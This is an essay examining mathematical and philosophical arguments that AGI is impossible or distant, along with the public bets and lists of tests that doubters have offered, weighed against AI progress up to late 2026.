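They define a complex system as one that, among other things, evolves, has parts that affect one another, behaves in ways that depend on context, and has no fixed set of possible states. Few people would deny that a human being is complex in this sense.

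However, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that their book also defines complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. On this second definition, it is trivially true that complex systems cannot be modelled that well, but the first premise needs proof because it now means that human intelligence cannot be either. On the other definition, the first premise is plainly true, but the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough still needs proof.

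### What "non-ergodic" means

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a thousand times and a thousand people who roll once each will both average close to 3.5. In symbols, the time average (1/T)∫X(t)dt of a quantity X approaches its expected value E[X] as the time T grows. In a non-ergodic process, the time average either never settles or settles on a different value, so what one observer sees depends on where the process started and what has happened since.

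Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble they take from Ole Peters, who writes on ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, an average factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a few enormous winners bring the expected wealth to about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

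The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a one-sentence model describes it exactly and is enough to calculate that about 14% of players will be ahead after 100 rounds. The source of the data also doesn't change. Every round has a one-half probability of being good, so a program that learned the odds from the early rounds could apply them to all the later ones. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still be possible to model, and even to learn from examples.

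Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. But this replaces a precisely defined property with a much vaguer one, and human behaviour is full of recurrent patterns, such as greetings, queues and word order. The essay grants that LLMs have models of "mostly correct syntax", and denies only that anyone can model the total behaviour of a brain. The dispute is then over two questions that the mathematics of ergodicity cannot answer: how much of what people do follows patterns that a machine could learn, and whether a machine needs the rest to perform human tasks.

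### Learning in a changing world

The third premise is sound mathematics. Training adjusts a model f to make its average error on n examples as small as possible:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers care about the expected error on future cases, R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]. If future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, statistical theorems imply that a small average error on enough examples, R̂, makes a small R likely. If the distribution changes, the theorems no longer apply. A spam filter that misjudged only 2% of last year's messages is not guaranteed to do as well on next year's, since spammers will have changed their methods.

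A spam filter with no guarantee of working next year may still work, depending on what has changed and what it learned. New wording will defeat a filter that learned a list of suspicious words, but one that learned to recognise a stranger asking for bank details may keep working for years. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires that a trained model will fail when the world changes, whereas statistics supports only the claim that nobody can promise it will succeed. How often models do fail has to be measured.

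The premise also applies to a model that stops learning when its training ends. A system that kept learning could adapt as its surroundings changed, though researchers have not fully solved continual learning. Training on examples is also only one way to build an AI system. Rapaport says the argument shows at most that statistical learning by neural networks won't produce AGI by itself, and suggests combining it with explicit reasoning and common-sense knowledge. That would be a "wrong method" doubt, which many researchers who expect AGI could accept.

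Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when their opponents also claim more than a theorem proves. Some believers in human-level AI cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data would find it. The theorem also assumes that there is a stable function to find.

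### Whether a machine needs a model of the mind

Landgrebe and Smith say that to reproduce a particular brain, scientists would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. No one can do this. But building a machine that can do what people do is a different task from predicting what one person's brain will do next.

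Rapaport distinguishes simulating an ability from emulating it. One system simulates another's ability if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also works the same way. Two programs that sort a list alphabetically by different methods simulate each other. People differ a good deal in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range, and it would not have to match any person's brain. Rapaport compares the book's argument to claiming that the moon can be reached only by ladder, and that no ladder could be long enough.

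Engineers, for example, built aeroplanes without a full model of birds or turbulent air. Both are complex systems, and the book describes turbulent air as impossible to compute. The engineers understood lift well enough, tested their designs and left wide margins for error.

Rapaport also thinks that the book sets a standard that people don't meet. It requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, though human drivers have accidents and we still say that they can drive. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument does not require perfection, and that nobody knows how to model the intelligence of even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. That is a fair description of what we now know about parrots, but it matters to AGI only if engineers have to understand an ability in animals before they can produce it in a machine. The engineers who made LLMs fluent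 did not first work out how people speak.

The essay itself raises a further difficulty for its argument. People live in the same changing world as machines, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. If coping with such a world requires an adequate model of it, then brains must contain one, so adequate models are possible. If coping does not require such a model, then a machine's lack of one is no obstacle.

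They could answer that a brain needs no model because it is itself a complex system, whereas a computer can only carry out mathematical instructions. Computers are limited in this way, but their instructions need not describe the thing they have to deal with. A thermostat contains no model of the weather, but it can keep a house warm through a winter that no forecaster could predict in detail, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Like a person, a system that observes, acts and adjusts can cope with much that it cannot predict.

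They also say that even an exact simulation of a brain would only reproduce "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and could not forecast an open environment. Every living person is also one such trajectory and cannot make such forecasts either. A machine that did as well as one ordinary person would be an AGI.

### Two senses of "cannot"

Mathematicians can prove that something is impossible by supposing that it is possible and deriving a contradiction, as they do to show that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book. He distinguishes a logical "cannot", meaning there can be no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, from an epistemic "cannot", meaning nobody now knows one. In his view, the book asserts the first but supports it with evidence for the second, such as a survey of AI projects that have fallen short.

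In their book, Landgrebe and Smith consider whether future mathematicians might find a method. They answer that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they cite the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman as having ruled such discoveries out. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton might have said the same about the calculus. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think that the human mind is capable" of the necessary mathematics, even with the help of algorithms that people have developed. This is a forecast about what people will discover. A long history of failure is some evidence for it, but AI systems have begun proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

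### A prediction that can fail

Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on constantly renewed data, provided the data are non-ergodic and the tests are "resistant to optimization". They argue that models cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", a token being a word or part of a word. The prediction matters a good deal because the claim "No machine will ever be an AGI" gives observers little to check in the meantime.

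That reason is false if taken literally. Most long sentences have never been written before, and LLMs respond sensibly to such sentences every day. In 2026, AI systems also found many proofs of open conjectures, which cannot have been in their training material. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle anything new.

The essay's own figures show that models do worse on new material, but they don't show such an inability. SWE-bench Pro is a programming benchmark that includes private commercial code, which AI developers could not have collected from the web. When it appeared in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on the older public benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gap is partly because the new tasks are longer and harder. They also blame model-written code for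 failures such as outages at Amazon in March 2026, but add in a footnote that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

They could defend a narrower version of the prediction. Games and mathematics have fixed rules, so a new game or theorem is a new case within a stable system, and their argument concerns surroundings where the rules themselves shift. But they would then have to give up some of their own evidence. They say that the failure they predict is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The rules of that puzzle never change, so if they count models' failures on it, they also have to count models' successes in games and mathematics.

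A fair test of the narrower version would use tasks in which other people keep changing what works, such as negotiating with opponents who learn from each round, or running a small shop for a year. Testers would give the same tasks to people, because people also do worse when conditions change. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, each change should hurt models' performance far more than people's, and should hurt newer models about as much as older ones. If they are wrong, the gap between models and people should shrink with newer models. They would have to approve the test beforehand, since otherwise they could dismiss any success by a model by saying the task was not "resistant to optimization".

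Success on such a test would remove the main reason for believing that no machine will ever be an AGI, though it would not strictly refute the claim. The argument depends on models being unable to handle change.

Their book also predicts that machines will fail in smaller ways, such as by missing puns or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test both predictions. As Rapaport says, people sometimes fail in these ways too, so an occasional lapse would prove little.

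### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a formal proof, something Rapaport found missing from Landgrebe and Smith's book. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. But they argue that nobody could produce a program that thinks like a human by training it on examples.

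They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. Her data are pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it, free of errors and bias. She may use any method of machine learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the human-like ones in situation s. With some reasonable probability, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, such that

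Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny if it does not shrink too fast as n, the length of the situation's description, increases.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this is intractable, meaning that the number of steps required grows faster than any fixed power of n. For a description 300 symbols long, a method that takes n² steps would take 90,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

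The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown to be intractable. It consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method of learning human-like behaviour.
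3. Give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". Run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on an unproven assumption that nearly all computer scientists believe. The assumption is roughly that some problems take a long time to solve even though their answers can be checked quickly.

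Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. Observations could support or undermine their prediction that rigorous tests will quickly expose the difference. But they also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If they apply that rule to every test a machine passes, no result could count against their prediction.

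### The assumption about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies the flaw in the third step. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but this step applies it to arbitrary strings. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings, so the argument doesn't reach a contradiction. Similarly, a person might pick up any human language by listening to it, yet learn nothing by listening to messages in a strong cipher.

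To show that the argument must be wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy applies the same reasoning to other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labelled photographs", every step still works, and the result is a "proof" that no machine could learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same steps would also show that no machine could learn to separate dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

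The proof shows that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and cryptography depends on it. To reach the conclusion about AGI, one would have to show that human behaviour is such a pattern. Much of it probably is not, because it is highly structured. A record of human chess games, for example, contains only moves that the rules allow.

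Guerzhoy reports that Iris van Rooij, the lead author, has suggested in reply that the data in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because some fast process must be able to generate them. Human behaviour meets that condition, since people act in real time, but so does the output of a cipher machine. The condition therefore doesn't make the data in the proof any more like human behaviour.

Children illustrate the flaw in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, so on their view a child's brain is a computational system that learns to behave like a human in a few years, from limited experience. It only has to learn human patterns, not every possible one, and evolution has given it a head start. Engineers may never find an equally good head start for a machine, but the proof does not show that they can't.

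Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to repairing the proof:

- A mathematician would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one.
- Learning systems have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data, as some networks suit images, so a proof would have to rule out tendencies that suit human behaviour.
- A doubter could point to small parts of human behaviour that no machine could learn from examples, such as enciphering messages with a secret key, but would have to explain why failing to learn them matters.

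He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour *is* learnable in a feasible time, and nobody has proved it. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his objection in 2026.

Even a repaired proof might not apply to AGI as most people define it. Dr Ingenia has to produce human-like behaviour, but a machine can do a task without doing it as a person would. A chess program that always finds a better move than any human player would choose isn't human-like, but it can still play chess.

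### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward the oldest and boldest of these mathematical arguments in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still cites it as a challenge to the idea that the mind is a computer.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program could apply. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that G is true although the system cannot prove it. They conclude that the mind is not a program, because whatever program someone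 proposes as a description of the mathematician's mind, the mathematician can do something the program can't.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. This may be possible for a short list of axioms. But if the system is supposed to describe everything the mathematician would ever accept as proved, the mathematician would have to know that they will never accept a contradiction. Good mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few basic laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

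*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) recounts that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both had concerns about arguments from Gödel's theorem because these arguments assume that human reasoning is infallible. This assumption is empirical because it is about people, and the evidence is against it. Without it, the theorem is compatible with the mind being a program that sometimes makes mistakes and cannot prove its own consistency.

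Lucas and Penrose's argument implies only that each machine must miss some truth that a person can see, so the new theorems that AI systems have proved do not refute it. But if people had an insight that no program could match, one might expect it to show in research mathematics, where machines are now doing well. Penrose does not rely on logic alone. Guerzhoy notes that he thinks the mind may be computational in some sense, though not in a way that an ordinary computer could match. Such a brain would have to use physical processes that no program can imitate, and physicists and neuroscientists can look for them.

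## Doubts stated as bets and lists of tests

Doubters can answer the charge that no evidence would change their minds by saying in advance what evidence would. Several have done so, and some have bet money on it. But their bets and lists vary in quality, and a machine can pass a badly chosen test without weakening the doubt much.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied that this was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by a set date. Barnett later reviewed the list and decided that most of the milestones were poor choices.

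| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and 80% would not show high competence |
| A training run that costs $1 billion or uses more than 10³⁰ calculations | Computing power used in training was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there in 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
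| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | A program could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than an expert had led him to think |
| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at close to human speed | Still a good test |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

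Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on what would happen by the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on what would happen by the start of 2030.

Within months Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett had known the problems only from other people's descriptions and selected examples. When he downloaded them, he found that many were simple. In November 2022 he announced that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, although he did not think he had lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both paid. Because they conceded before AI systems won gold at the 2025 olympiad, nobody had to rule on the remaining milestones.

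These are doubters who named a test, watched the evidence come in and admitted defeat years early. But the bet was a weaker test of their doubt than it looked. Someone who stakes an amount s to win an amount w will come out ahead on average if their chance of winning is above

s ÷ (s + w)

To expect a profit on the 2030 bet, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a better than 25% chance of winning (500 ÷ 2,000). When they made the bet, Barnett said he expected to lose it but had accepted because the odds were good. After Minerva, he put his chances at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even points, so by his own estimates he could no longer expect to profit from either bet.

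A result that a doubter already expects cannot weaken her doubt much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 70% confident that AGI is far off. She thinks AI has a 55% chance of reaching two of the milestones by 2030 if she is right, and a 95% chance if she is wrong. When AI reaches them, her confidence should fall from 70% to about 57%. Barnett had always thought that AI would pass such benchmarks well before it could reshape the economy, but he still moved his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047.

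Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted the bet, and one commenter wondered whether believers in short timelines really believed what they said. The odds are a simpler explanation. Accepting the 2026 bet made sense only for someone who thought AI would probably reach two milestones in under four years, and the 2030 bet required more than 75% confidence. The original post had claimed only a 30% chance of danger. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should have given the milestones a much higher one. That is reasonable for the benchmarks but not for the dishwashing milestone, since a program could be dangerous without being able to wash dishes.

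People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for money that arrives after it. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay him back with winnings if the world is still here in 2030.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a more ambitious bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks from earlier essays in which Marcus had proposed criteria for AGI. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

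A panel of judges approved by both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They are to assess whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage follows robotics less closely.

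The judges have not ruled on anything yet. On the evidence up to December 2026, the tasks stand roughly as follows.

| Task | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Needs a trial on films that no model has read about | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Perhaps within reach by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
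| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Good prose is not enough, because every fact must have a reliable source | Plausible |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Progress on several games, some of them unfamiliar | Probably met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A single invented case would count as a failure | Plausible |
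| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models often complete very large tasks if the results are easy to check | Close |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Long AI writing is still weak | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same weakness | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | New mathematics, much of it important | Arguable |
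| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI systems now write such proofs for new theorems | Probably met |

The estimate for novels comes from Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, who thought AI could perhaps pass that task by the end of 2025 but could not pass any four tasks. The evidence on games comes mainly from Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scored ten of her own predictions in August. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June. That game is old and has many published guides, so the result is weak evidence about new games. In the newer *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents using software designed for the game won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. This is far below a top player, but the bet requires only the basics. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on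 ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, also favour Brundage.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models completing very large software engineering (SWE) jobs. Because these jobs are easy to verify, a model can keep correcting its work when tests show what is wrong. The programming bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs, but a non-expert user can't supply such tests for every feature.

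Brundage's bet is hard to win because AI must succeed at so many tasks. If it fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight others, including the discoveries. Even if each of the eight had an independent 80% chance, AI would manage them all only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. The tasks are not independent, since a model that never invents a legal case is also less likely to invent a fact in an obituary, so the true figure would be higher. On the Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people also gave Brundage a 17% chance. They gave AI much better chances on some individual tasks, including 99% for reading novels and 90% for converting proofs, both before 2030.

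Both men agree that success on eight tasks "would be strong evidence for the G (General)" in AGI. Marcus agreed in writing, three years before the deadline, on a result that would count heavily against his doubt, so his doubt is open to evidence.

If Brundage loses, however, that will be much weaker evidence about whether AGI has arrived. Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults can do only four of the tasks. Two require expert ability, and the remaining four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. AI has to manage at least two of those last four to reach the eight that Brundage needs. Hardly anyone can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and no one has shown that they can also write Pulitzer-calibre books and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system could do almost every cognitive task that an ordinary person can and still lose the bet for Brundage. One reader of the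 original post commented that these tasks verge on superintelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal.

We also can't learn much about Marcus's beliefs from the stakes. By the formula above, he needed only a 2,000 ÷ 22,000 chance of winning, about 9%, to break even, so even someone who was 90% sure that AI would succeed could have taken his side. Brundage needed about 91%. Marcus and Brundage wrote in a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They also promised to donate the money whoever wins, so each risks only the choice of charity.

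Marcus took a clearer position in a separate forecast, predicting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he would not be shocked if none had been reliably solved by then. Taylor judges the forecast correct. This result supports Marcus's doubt only a little, because many people who expected AGI by 2030 would also have expected AI to manage only a few of the tasks after one year.

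### Six kinds of evidence

Other doubters have listed evidence without betting. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, wrote to members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has spent heavily on preparing for AGI. She thinks AI companies are overvalued and AGI is nowhere near, but grants that AGI is possible in principle and that people will probably build it eventually. She combines the "not soon" doubt with a "wrong method" doubt about LLMs.

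In the discussion under the essay, Bouchard asked a critic what would show that belief in near-term AGI was a mistake. She then listed six kinds of evidence that would help convince her that her own doubts were wrong, and gave each a weight out of five.

| Evidence | Weight | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI profitable enough to justify the investment | 3 | Unclear |
| Significant progress on basic problems such as generalisation, data efficiency, planning, continual learning and reliability | 5 | Partly met |
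| Self-driving without human help or artificially easy conditions | 4 | Probably not met |
| Profitable and impressive new uses of humanoid robots | 4 | Probably not met |
| AI producing correct new ideas by itself | 5 | Met in mathematics |
| An agent that learns *StarCraft II* by trial and error alone, with no more practice than an earlier system, AlphaStar, had | 3 | Unknown |

The critic replied that AI had already achieved the first five "to substantial degrees". Bouchard answered that this phrase could mean almost anything, and that without it most of the claims were plainly false. For example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said that people still assisted its cars.

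Bouchard's complaint about the phrase was justified, but some of her own items have the same fault. "Significant progress" on basic research problems has no threshold. The critic counted his belief that AI companies' sales would soon cover their costs towards profitable uses. Bouchard explained that she meant profits for the businesses that use AI, since a company can make money selling AI to businesses that never profit from it. The distinction is sensible, but she drew it only after the critic had claimed success.

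The evidence from 2026 on basic research problems is mixed. Models are better at learning a game as they play it, and they can work on software for longer. But Planned Obsolescence says that AI agents are still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, because their reliability and judgement are too poor.

The item on new ideas matters most, since Bouchard gave it full weight and AI has made the most progress there. She asked for AI systems that "autonomously and independently" produce correct new ideas, and ruled out systems that only help people search the literature. Planned Obsolescence reports that by mid-August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Formal proof checkers, programs that verify every step of an argument, confirmed these results. In July several AI systems earned perfect scores at the mathematical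 olympiad, where every system had failed the hardest problem a year earlier. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

A doubter could object that people usually choose the problems, but finding a proof that generations of mathematicians missed takes new ideas, whoever posed the question. AI has therefore met Bouchard's item if it includes mathematics. According to Taylor, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a higher standard for AGI, under which a system should invent important conjectures as well as prove existing ones.

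Whether it includes mathematics is less certain. She listed science, technology, engineering, medicine, philosophy, economics and psychology, followed by "etc." Mathematics would normally belong in such a list, but she later denied that it was one of her examples.

### What would count as a warning

The denial came in an exchange with another commenter, who asked whether anything would make Bouchard expect AI to have new mathematical ideas before it had them. The commenter proposed FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest section, Tier 4, contains problems written by research mathematicians. Some can take an expert weeks. The best model at the time, in December 2025, had scored 18%. The commenter asked whether 40% would be a sign that AI would soon make real contributions to mathematics.

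The commenter also suggested four reasons Bouchard might have for saying no, each of which would have led to a different test. She might think the problems needed no real creativity, or suspect that developers had trained their models on the answers. She might want a higher score, such as 90%. Or she might expect that by the time models scored that well, their developers would have reached the limits of the training method.

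Bouchard chose none of them. She objected that she had said what evidence would make her expect AGI, and the commenter was now asking her to forecast when it would arrive. She also doubted that the benchmark would predict much. Models had done well on written tests since GPT-4, yet she knew of no case in which one had produced a notable new idea in "any academic or technical field". A problem that requires creativity from a person may not require it from a computer, as chess shows.

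The commenter replied that this argument would work against any evidence short of the achievement itself, because a doubter could always say that machines might pass a test and fail the real task, however similar the two were. The commenter thought it better to examine each test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Passing a bar exam is a poor guide to whether a model can work as a lawyer, because lawyers do many things that the exam doesn't test. A mathematician's work also involves more than proving things, but a system that proves the right things is already contributing. The commenter called FrontierMath "somewhat meaningful" and expected AI to make real contributions to mathematics in six to nine years.

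Bouchard said that a machine as playful and curious as a toddler or a cat would interest her far more than one that did mathematics, and would make her think AGI might be coming soon. She would compare an AI that was good at mathematics to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which transformed one field without bringing AGI any closer. When the commenter asked how much a score of 80% by June 2027 would change her view of AI's creativity, she repeated her answer about toddlers and cats. She added that she had made no forecasts about AI and mathematics, and had not listed mathematics as a kind of evidence.

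About eight months later, AI systems were proving open conjectures. The believer in this exchange had expected that to take at least six years, so the events of 2026 proved that forecast wrong. Bouchard had made no forecast, so she wasn't wrong about mathematics, but she gets no credit for being right about it either.

Bouchard was right that the question had changed. Evidence that AI will soon do original mathematics differs from evidence that AGI is near, so a person can consistently expect the mathematics soon without expecting AGI soon. The commenter agreed, and thought AGI was probably more than 20 years away.

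Her treatment of mathematics is also consistent with her claim elsewhere in the discussion that computers' inability to play chess would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but their success at it is not strong evidence for imminent AGI. She could think the same about mathematics. Likelihood ratios support her claim about chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computers would have a 99% chance of playing chess well if AGI were near and an 80% chance if it were not. Success then favours imminent AGI by a ratio of only 99 to 80, while failure counts against it by 20 to 1.

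She also answered part of the challenge about accepting nothing short of the achievement itself. A machine with the curiosity of a cat would change her mind about AGI, and it could come before AGI because it would be far from human-level AI. She did not name any result that would have warned her about AI's mathematical ability.

Her denial is harder to reconcile with her earlier words. She dismissed good test scores because no model had produced a new idea in any academic or technical field, which implied that a new idea in any such field, including mathematics, would matter. If proofs of open conjectures don't count, she needs to say what they lack that an original idea in physics or economics would have. If she answered, for example, that the idea must come from a field where nobody can check it by computer, the item would become a harder but still testable claim.

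Bouchard's best argument against trusting benchmarks came from translation. LLMs had mastered its basic skills by 2023, yet demand for human translators was still growing more than two years later. She also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's incorrect 2016 forecast that AI would take over radiologists' work within five years. These cases show that a model's skill is a poor guide to employment. They are weaker evidence about what models can do, because demand for translators could grow even if machines translated perfectly well, for example if clients wanted a person to take responsibility for the result.

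Bouchard evidently remained sceptical after the year's mathematical results, since in October 2026 she published *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*. This is consistent with her own criteria. She said that each of the six kinds of evidence alone, and especially several together, would go a long way towards convincing her, but she did not say how far each would go or how many she would need. Only one kind has clearly appeared, and even that depends on whether mathematics counts.

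### A bet on economic growth

The most precise of the four tests is about the economy. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that the participants agreed on social media in August 2026. They are betting on whether, by the end of 2033, AI will have made American output per person grow by at least 15% within a single year.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who says it might, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total the doubters have risked $240,000 to win $60,000. They come out ahead on average only if their chance of winning is above 80%, so accepting these odds is some evidence of how confident they are. The believers need a chance above only 20%, so even they may think they will probably lose.

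The terms anticipate several ways in which the result could mislead:

- **Recovery from a recession.** Output has to be 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. If it fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 98, it would have grown by 15.3% in a year, but the believers would need 115 to win.
- **Who counts as a person.** The calculation uses only the human population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.
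- **Revised statistics.** If growth appears to be between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. Revisions after the bet has been settled do not reopen it.
- **Disputes.** A neutral arbiter decides if the statistics become ambiguous or the government stops publishing them.

Economists would mostly side with Moll. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. At that rate, output takes well over five years to rise by 15%. Economists and AI experts still expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050 when asked to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The bet has seven years left, and nothing so far suggests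 explosive growth. Zacks (2026), an investment research firm, put American growth in the second quarter at 1.5%.

The weak point of the bet is the link between growth and AGI, because laws, slow construction and cautious employers could all delay the economic effects of a machine that could do almost any cognitive task. Believers in AGI can therefore also expect the doubters to win the bet. Taylor reports that Barnett, for example, forecasts that growth will not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, even though Barnett expects much of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, to look roughly correct until then.

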